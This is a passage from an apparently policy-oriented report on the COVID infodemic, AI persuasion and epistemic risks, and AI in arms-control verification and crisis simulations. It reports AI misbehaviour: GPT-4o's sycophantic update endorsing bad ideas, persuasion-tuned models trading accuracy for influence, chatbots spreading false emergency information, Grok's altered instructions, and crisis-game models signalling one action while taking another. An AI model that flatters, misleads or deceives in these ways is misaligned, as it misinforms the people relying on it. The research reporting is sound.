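Budak and colleagues argue that public debate greatly exaggerates how much false content people see online. Large view counts mean little without a total for comparison. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 had 776 million views, but that was only 0.04% of all views. False and extreme content also mainly reaches a small group of people who look for it. In one dataset they cite, from 2016 to 2019, less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

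Surveys can overstate what people believe and do. In 2020, 4% of respondents to a US government survey said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to protect themselves from COVID. Researchers who repeated the survey traced such answers to careless or joking respondents, some of whom also claimed to have recently had a fatal heart attack. Many surveys offer no "don't know" option, so people guess, and their wrong guesses look like false beliefs.

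Many studies also mistake correlation for cause. In early 2021, for example, the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users shared in a US county predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. The posts may have changed people's minds, but a local report of a death after vaccination could have increased both the misinformation and the hesitancy. Distrust of government can likewise lead someone to read conspiracy theories and to refuse a vaccine, without either causing the other.

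The sceptics disagree with Allen and colleagues less than it might seem, and Duncan Watts co-wrote both papers. Both find that few people see outright falsehoods. The infodemic looks large only if it includes accurate but misleading stories, which fact-checkers mostly do not flag.

Even when average exposure to false content is low, a small group that refuses vaccines can keep an outbreak going if its members live near one another. The evidence also comes mainly from rich Western countries. Budak and colleagues expect more false content elsewhere, partly because in 2020 Facebook devoted only 13% of the hours it spent dealing with misleading content to countries outside the US.

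### Official errors and suppressed dissent

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, blames much of the damage on officials, scientists and journalists. It argues that governments adopted drastic measures on thin evidence and that educated elites treated disagreement as immoral. In Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), Lee says that a 2019 WHO report stressed that the evidence for most measures against a respiratory pandemic was poor. The report recommended that some, including border closures and contact tracing, not be used under any circumstances. Governments around the world adopted them a few months later and told people they were following the science.

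In October 2020 the Great Barrington Declaration, written by three epidemiologists, called for relaxing restrictions on people at low risk. Critics in government and public health quickly labelled it "dangerous" and "fringe", according to Harvard Gazette's *What we still need to learn from pandemic* (2025). Platforms also treated open questions as settled. From February to May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made, then reversed the policy as more scientists called for an investigation of a possible laboratory leak. Officials were also not always candid. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public that masks would not protect them and that health workers needed the supply. In April the government recommended face coverings for everyone.

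Lee compared the 50 states and found no significant difference in COVID mortality between Democratic and Republican states before vaccines arrived, although Democratic states kept schools closed for longer. This is weak evidence that the restrictions failed, because 50 states is a small sample and the virus hit New York before anyone knew how to treat it. Governors also tended to tighten rules when deaths were already rising, which can hide any benefit of the rules. Lee says the data cannot show that the measures had no effect.

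By January 2023, mortality was nearly 30% higher in Republican states. Republicans were less likely to get vaccinated, so beliefs about vaccines probably explain much of that gap, wherever those beliefs came from.

The dissenters also made serious errors. In March 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, later a co-author of the declaration, suggested that COVID might kill as few as 20,000 to 40,000 Americans, but more than a million died. Macedo replies that this was a low-end possibility in an article whose main point was the need for better data. His defence is reasonable, and it also shows why officials should have answered such arguments openly.

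Allen and colleagues measured the effect of headlines on vaccination, but nobody has measured how much the official errors reduced trust. The two explanations are also compatible, because a platform that wrongly deletes one claim gives its users a reason to doubt later deletions, even correct ones.

### What fast communication made possible

Social media also carried some of the earliest warnings. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates on WeChat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Screenshots spread within hours, and the police reprimanded him a few days later.

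Scientists shared data just as quickly. On 11 January 2020 Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai, with the Australia-based virologist Edward Holmes, posted the virus's genome on an open website, and Holmes announced it on Twitter. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the sequence for a vaccine. In June, a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers announced the result at once and posted a preprint six days later, weeks before a journal published it.

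The same openness added to the flood of information. Researchers published more than 23,500 articles about COVID in the first six months (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*), far more than any doctor could read. A preprint reporting dramatic benefits from the antiparasitic drug ivermectin circulated for about eight months before its host withdrew it over apparent problems with the data.

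Facebook could also change behaviour for the better. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas 2020, Emily Breza and colleagues ran Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home for the holidays, and chose at random which areas would see more of them. People in counties shown more of the advertisements travelled slightly less, and infections afterwards were 3.5% lower in the targeted postcodes. The trial was randomised and ran on the real platform, so it is stronger evidence than anyone has for the effect of false posts on infections.

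### What the pandemic left behind

Childhood vaccination rates have fallen since the pandemic, including for diseases unrelated to COVID. The figures below come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), England's health authorities, and WHO and UNICEF.

| Measure | Before or early in the pandemic | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US kindergartners vaccinated against measles | 95.2% (2019–20) | 92.5% (2024–25) |
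| US kindergartners exempt from at least one vaccine | 2.5% (2019–20) | 3.6% (2024–25) |
| Five-year-olds in England with both measles doses | 86.8% (2019–20) | 83.7% (2024–25) |
| Infants worldwide with a first measles dose | 86% (2019) | 84% (2024) |

Stopping measles from spreading requires vaccination coverage of about 95%, so even a small fall can let it spread. The US had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years, and three people died. But the largest outbreak that year began in a Texas community that had avoided vaccines long before COVID. England's coverage was already falling before 2020, and clinic closures explain some of the missed doses elsewhere. The infodemic may have contributed, but these totals can't show how much.

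Trust in health agencies fell further than vaccination did. In polls by KFF, a health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025. Lower trust could weaken the response to the next epidemic, since countries with more trust tended to have fewer COVID infections. Much of the later fall came from Democrats reacting to new leadership. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom Instagram had banned in 2021 over false claims about vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and that June dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health the same year.

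More than half of US states have passed laws limiting the emergency powers of health officials. Supporters see the laws as a correction after officials overreached, but the laws leave those states with fewer options against a deadlier virus.

Platforms largely dropped the policies they had adopted during the pandemic. Twitter stopped enforcing its rules on COVID misinformation in November 2022. Meta, which owns Facebook, ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users, though at first it kept fact-checkers in other countries. Later that year YouTube offered some people it had banned for false claims about COVID a way to return. User-written notes can add context to an accurate but misleading headline, which is an advantage over the old system, but they often appear only after most people have seen the post.

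The next infodemic will be harder to measure. *Misinformed about misinformation* reports that US research centres have closed after lawsuits and that platforms share less data with outsiders. Allen and colleagues needed Facebook's record of views to show that the flagged links were a small part of the problem.

### What carries over to AI

A shortage of false posts never limited the infodemic. In 2021, anyone could copy a flagged story for free, yet such stories got only 0.3% of the views. AI can write false posts very cheaply, but as long as they compete for attention in the same feeds, a tenfold increase in their number may increase exposure by far less than tenfold. A more serious risk is a widely used AI tool that reduces a careful article to one alarming sentence, as the *Tribune* headline did. A developer that checked only for false statements would miss this problem.

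The finding that a small group sees most of the false content on social media may not apply to chatbots. That concentration depends on people choosing whom to follow, whereas someone with no interest in conspiracy theories might ask a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe. If a popular model gave a misleading answer, it could reach people who would never have joined an antivaccine group, though its effect would depend on how persuasive the conversation was. But the company could correct the answer for everyone at once, which nobody could do for a story that thousands of Facebook users had already shared.

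Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders can't count how many people received a bad answer. Health agencies could still prepare for an emergency by adapting the method that Allen and colleagues used. They could show a chatbot's answers about a new vaccine to randomly chosen people, measure the change in their intention to get vaccinated, and multiply it by how often users ask each question. Only the AI companies have that usage data, so governments would need to secure access before an outbreak.

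## AI, public belief and public debate

Social media mostly carries posts that people write for one another, whereas a chatbot replies to each person directly and can keep arguing for as long as that person continues the conversation. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) warn that AI endangers people's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. They describe three mechanisms: AI can persuade and manipulate people; it encourages cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool instead of doing it oneself; and it creates feedback loops in which people and models draw on each other's output, which narrows the range of ideas in circulation.

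This kind of damage would weaken the response to every hazard, because officials and the public have to work out what is true before they can act sensibly. But Yang and colleagues also think AI could improve people's reasoning more than any earlier tool, though not by default. The evidence is much better for persuasion than for the other two mechanisms, and some of it shows that chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate.

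### How far a chatbot can move opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by 9.4 points. With GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o was much less persuasive than a conversation with it.

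The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive and what happens to its accuracy.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
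| Ten times as much computing in the first stage of training | +1.6 | Higher, if later training is the same |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Using personal details about the participant added only 0.4 points, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some studies in which personalisation added about 3 points.

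Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so the inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. More likely, a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a developer who trains a model to be persuasive could make it less truthful without intending to deceive anyone.

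Effects on the choice between candidates are smaller. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. Political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. In all the countries studied, models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

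Newer models also did better than advertisements in a direct comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The video lasted no more than a minute, while the typical conversation ran to seven turns, so part of the chatbot's advantage may come from the extra time. The study also casts doubt on whether the finding about facts applies generally, because telling GPT-4.1 to use information cut its effect from 17 points to 13.

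People in these experiments were paid to take part, and in Lin's study they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a survey, a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose that one adult in fifty has a conversation that moves them by 9.4 points, and that 40% of this shift remains a month later. Average opinion across the country would then have moved by less than a tenth of a point. The effect could be much larger for a chatbot that half the country already consults every week, so the companies behind the popular assistants matter more here than campaigns do.

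### From opinions to actions

Containment often depends on what people do, and changes in their opinions are a poor guide to their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after a conversation with a model. To sign, participants had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. Those who had talked with a model about the petition were more likely to sign than those who had talked with one about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

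The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions the most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting people to sign. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The two reported correlations between these effects are close to zero, but one is based on 15 versions of the chatbot and the other on 8, too few to rule out a moderate link.

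### Correcting false beliefs

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used conversations with AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, or discussed an unrelated subject with those in a control group. The conversations about the evidence reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

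Conversations with AI also weaken economic misconceptions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's leading politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, and they argued back more.

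The 1.20 points probably overstate ChatGPT's effect, because every participant had just expressed the misconception and some would have given a milder answer the second time without any conversation. This shift would have happened with or without the warning, so the warning probably removed more than 28% of the true effect. Politicians who call a model biased could therefore make corrections less effective among their own supporters, whether or not the accusation is fair.

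Chatbots can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In a study released in January 2026, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue either for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. With its safety training removed, the model raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it, and the standard version had similar effects. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. But the model was much less effective at promoting the theory when instructed to use only accurate information, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

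Together, these studies show why one ability serves both purposes. A model that can quickly find relevant claims and fit them to a person's objections will do so for either side. Truth has some advantage, because a model limited to accurate material has less to use when arguing for a false claim, but this helps only if someone has imposed that limit.

### Helping groups agree

AI can also help groups find common ground. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024, collects short written opinions from a small group and drafts several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks the winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it. In a study of more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the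 machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

The human mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a trained facilitator. Agreeing on a paragraph is also easier than agreeing on who will pay for something. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested a different approach, in which an AI assistant suggested ways for one person in a heated online conversation to rephrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, which may help officials who want to calm a debate without seeming to steer it.

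Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to extend this kind of discussion to many thousands of people by summarising contributions, translating them and keeping the exchange civil. They acknowledge that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. A summary could therefore leave out a warning from the one person who has spotted a hazard, as could software that sorts comments for an agency.

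X, formerly Twitter, lets users attach notes to misleading posts and shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. In July 2025 it began letting AI programs draft notes, but people still rate them. In an earlier experiment called *Supernotes*, a model combined users' proposed notes into a new one, and readers preferred the result to the best existing note 75% of the time, though this doesn't establish that the new notes were accurate. AI drafts could reduce the delay that makes user-written notes less effective, but the notes would still have to wait for ratings.

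### Letting the model decide

Cognitive offloading, unlike persuasion, can happen without anyone trying to change a person's mind. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) applies the term "belief offloading" to cases such as accepting a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the arguments about a proposed chemical plant and then weighs them still takes part in forming the belief, but someone who asks whether to oppose the plant and adopts the answer does not.

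*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that surveys link frequent use of AI with weaker critical thinking, but people who dislike hard thinking may simply use AI more. Randomised trials avoid this problem, and in a series of them *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it. This is good evidence of a short-term effect on individual tasks. It is still unknown whether years of use make citizens worse at judging public questions. To find out, researchers would have to compare using AI with what people did before, which was often to copy the opinion of a friend or a newspaper.

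### Feedback loops

AI developers train models on human writing, people use those models to write, and some of the resulting text is used to train later models. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 9% of recently published US news articles were partly or wholly written by AI.

Rare ideas are the first to disappear from such a loop. Suppose that one document in a thousand mentions an unusual side effect of a drug, and that a new model learns from 1,000 documents drawn at random from the old model's output. The chance that none of them mentions it is

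(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 37%

If a piece of information drops out of a model's output, later models trained only on that output can't recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this process, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. Other researchers then showed that developers can avoid it by keeping the original human text and adding model-generated text to it. Real training sets also contain far more than 1,000 documents, so anything widely recorded is unlikely to be lost completely.

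AI can also narrow the range of what people write. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these stories better on average, but the stories resembled one another more than those written without the model's ideas. Researchers have shown separate parts of the loop in laboratories or over short periods, but nobody has yet followed the whole loop through a society and measured a loss of important ideas.

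### Control, training and checking

Whoever controls a model can change what it tells millions of people. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed because the replies were strange. A slight bias in answers about one chemical or one candidate would be far harder to spot.

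Limiting who has the most advanced models would not prevent misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and used a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The large companies' main advantage is their audience, which such a model would not have.

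Companies can also make a model less accurate unintentionally, through what they train it to maximise. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because the model had started flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. The company attributed this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like to hear that they are right, so a model trained for their approval learns to agree with them, even when they are wrong about a danger.

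Outside checks could catch both kinds of problem. Marchal and colleagues want trust in AI to depend on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can test, with technical records of where information came from. Researchers can already ask each popular model the same questions every week and publish any changes in the answers. Checking by individual users is less dependable, because a list of sources helps only the readers who open it. *AI for epistemics* suggests that most of the task may be getting more people to care about accuracy.

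### When millions ask at once

Chatbots can misinform people during emergencies. A model's training ended before the event, so it has to rely on web searches, which in the first hours may return more rumours than reliable reports. After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula in July 2025, Grok told some users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled while it was still in force. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney that December, Grok described a genuine video of a bystander disarming a gunman as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree.

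Such incidents show what can go wrong but not how often. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters judge about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including outdated information, in 20%. Today's models are better, but most of those questions were easier than questions about an unfolding disaster.

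NewsGuard, a company that sells ratings of news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Some of the tests tried to elicit falsehoods, so the rate in ordinary use is lower than 35%. The fall in declined questions is still worrying, because early in an emergency the right answer is often that nobody knows yet.

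Relying on a few models also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that 1,000 people in a flooded region want to know whether their tap water is safe, and that any source has a 5% chance of being wrong. If each person consults a different, independent source, about 50 will get the wrong answer, and neighbours who compare answers will notice the disagreement. If everyone asks the same model, they all get the same answer, with a 5% chance that it is wrong. The average number of people with a wrong answer is the same, but when everyone uses one model, nobody hears a conflicting answer, so the company that runs it may take longer to learn of a mistake.

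Chatbots could also be very useful in an emergency. They can explain an evacuation order in dozens of languages at any hour, and the petition experiments suggest that they might be best at getting people to act on an order they already accept. This is an extrapolation, since signing a petition takes very little effort, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to weightier decisions such as vaccination.

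Agencies could measure the main weakness, chatbots' delay in reflecting official updates, during real events. Storm and tsunami warnings carry exact times, so a weather service could ask each major chatbot every few minutes whether a warning is in force and record how long its answer takes to reflect each official change. An hour's delay could be fatal in a tsunami but would hardly matter in a slow-moving epidemic.

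## Diplomacy and international agreements

A government can regulate only the people within its reach, so controlling hazards that cross borders requires agreements with other governments. Past agreements on dangerous technologies tended to work when the parties agreed on the danger, each gained something from joining, and each could find out if another cheated. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientific assessments gave the parties a shared understanding of the danger, trade rules and a fund gave them reasons to join, and air measurements that no single government controlled could reveal cheating.

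AI could make each condition easier or harder to meet. The best evidence is about detecting cheating. Most of what researchers know about AI in bargaining and crises comes from games and simulations.

### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their chemical weapons and production sites. Together they declared about 72,300 tonnes of weapons and 97 sites, according to NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out 2,053 inspections at destruction sites. The United States finished destroying the last declared stocks in July 2023.

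The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Each member uses its own resources to judge whether the others comply, as UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023) explains. The treaty's 2023 budget was $2.1 million, which paid for meetings and a four-person support unit, according to IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, by comparison, spends about €80 million a year and employs around 500 people.

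The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. No foreign government had the right to inspect the site. Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992.

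Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001 after a US review found 37 serious problems with it. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, officials concluded that inspections would endanger biodefence research and trade secrets without stopping a determined cheat. Other countries thought the draft struck a reasonable balance. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote Ambassador Donald Mahley as saying that the traditional approach "is not a workable structure for biological weapons". A military stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of chemicals and a large plant, whereas a small culture of bacteria can multiply within days in equipment that vaccine makers also use.

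This makes the two treaties an imperfect comparison, because whether governments accepted inspectors depended partly on whether they expected inspection to work. Inspectors also miss things. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Any member can demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has in almost thirty years.

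### Agreeing on the facts

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention still have no permanent body to assess new science. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), they made progress on creating one in August 2026 but had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027. Many delegations have few staff. A delegation of two could use a language model to translate proposals, compare drafts and summarise research that a larger country would give to a team of specialists. This benefit is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and delegates may distrust a summary written by a rival country's model.

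Forged evidence could make a shared assessment harder to reach. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government cited documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, found they were fake. One letter dated 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. A forger with a language model could easily avoid that kind of mistake. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a January 2025 workshop, also warns of deepfakes in images, video, audio and text.

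Good fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, though governments did so before AI. After a chlorine attack killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma in 2018, Russia said that the scene had been staged. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force in 2023, based partly on physical evidence such as the gas cylinders and chemical samples. Language models can't forge a sample that inspectors collect, seal and send to several laboratories. Physical evidence will probably matter more as photographs and documents become less convincing, which favours treaties that let inspectors collect it.

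### What each side gains

Whether a government keeps an agreement depends partly on what it could gain by breaking it. Suppose that it gains *B* from cheating if nobody notices and loses *L* if someone does, and that the chance of detection is *d*. Cheating doesn't pay when

*d* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

A 20% chance of detection is enough if the loss is four times the gain, but the chance has to be 50% if the gain rises to equal the loss. Rivalry over AI raises the gain, *B*, for any agreement to limit AI itself, because each side may believe that a secret lead would be worth a lot. The rivalry could also hurt other treaties, for example if governments refuse to let foreign inspectors near laboratories that use their most advanced models.

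Skilled negotiators can make an agreement more attractive by finding concessions to trade. Suppose two countries are negotiating over inspection rules and funding. The first values getting its way on inspections at 8 points and on funding at 2, and the second has the opposite priorities. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 5 points. If each gives way on the issue it cares less about, both get 8. Software could search for such trades across hundreds of clauses, but only if the countries told it their real priorities, which each has a reason to exaggerate.

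Experiments with AI negotiators are promising but far from real diplomacy. In 2022 Meta's researchers entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private deals and then move at the same time. Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) analysed about two dozen further games and found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, and that people were better at persuasion.

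Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) asked people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the resulting programs. Warm negotiators, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more deals. The best-known experiment in AI mediation is still the Habermas Machine, which helped small groups agree on written statements. No one in these studies had to give up a weapon or persuade a parliament to ratify the result. Human mediators in peace talks can also offer money or security guarantees from the governments behind them, which a program cannot offer on its own.

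### Detecting cheating

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of the work is reviewing footage that shows no activity.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, has started using AI to review surveillance images. Software from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre can cut the number of events inspectors must review from 700 in six months to 11, according to the Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). No existing model could recognise the equipment, and every plant looks different. Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues therefore train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, as they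 describe in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (2026). A general vision model processes each image, and a small classifier, trained on examples labelled by an inspector, detects whether it shows anything relevant. To save labelling time, the software selects useful images for the inspector to label and applies those labels to other images.

The developers say the tool still spots everything that matters, but the 98% reduction measures how much work it saves, which doesn't show how well it catches cheating. A tool that missed one relevant event in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 events in a test. Footage of a country diverting nuclear material is also extremely rare, so a test mostly shows how well the tool recognises ordinary activity, and a country that was cheating would try to make the diversion look ordinary.

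The evidence on AI analysis of satellite images is thinner. The IAEA workshop recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for this analysis. It also concluded that AI can't replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a country's compliance. Software also can't help much when a government withdraws access, as Iran did in June 2022 by removing 27 of the agency's cameras.

Most of the OPCW work that AI could speed up is paperwork. About 90 countries submit declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to type in the data. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by an expert group, recommends building a system to digitise the declarations, with people checking the results. The system could then compare declarations automatically. For example, if one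 country declares that it exported 100 tonnes of a controlled chemical and the buyer declares only 60, the difference needs an explanation. The group advises the OPCW to follow the IAEA in preserving documents exactly as submitted, because software that changed the 60 to 100 would hide the discrepancy.

AI could also make the traditional signs of weapons work less useful. Automated laboratories need less human expertise and can take orders from abroad, so the OPCW group expects more of the evidence to lie in records such as unusual requests to chemical-design software. Private companies hold those records, and the treaty's negotiators wrote its inspection rules long before such services existed. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-design model, set to favour toxicity, had proposed 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The researchers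 made none of them, and making a molecule is much harder than designing one. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, listed or not, but routine inspections depend heavily on its lists.

AI could make violations of the biological weapons treaty easier to detect, but the treaty has no inspectors to follow up. Suppose that two of 190 members are cheating, and that an AI system searching trade records and satellite images flags 90% of cheating members and 5% of honest ones. It would flag about 11 countries, nine or ten of them innocent. Inspectors could visit all 11. Without inspectors, the main formal remedy is a complaint to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia tried this in 2022 with allegations about US-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

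### Language models in simulated crises

Some researchers have tested what language models recommend when negotiations have failed and war is close. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes signalled one action and took another. None ever accommodated the other side or withdrew, though they sometimes reduced the violence.

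In a larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country being advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but they recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. That combined rate averaged 31% when they were advising North Korea and 10% when they were advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

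The same model often changed its advice when asked a question again, which an official who asked only once would not notice. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others.

These results are weak evidence of how real leaders would behave. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, although they cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Their models also had to choose from a fixed list of responses. In the arms-control scenarios, one model refused to cooperate 72% of the time and another 69%. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating under certain conditions. John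 F. Kennedy did something similar in 1962, when he helped to end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove US missiles from Turkey, but the original list had no option for a private offer.

The studies are more useful as a warning about AI advice, particularly if leaders have little time to question it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to assess a computer's warning of five incoming US missiles, and rightly judged it a false alarm. AI could help an officer like Petrov check other sensors, but it could also lead commanders to expect an answer in seconds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Other countries can't easily check that promise, and it means less if the human only has time to approve what a machine recommends.

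### Recent attempts to agree on AI

Diplomats took up AI quickly. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments in Seoul the following May. But in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement from a summit in Paris.

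Britain has since become more ambitious. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented it as an honest broker for a global agreement, to be negotiated while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports. On 30 November he set out what he called a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

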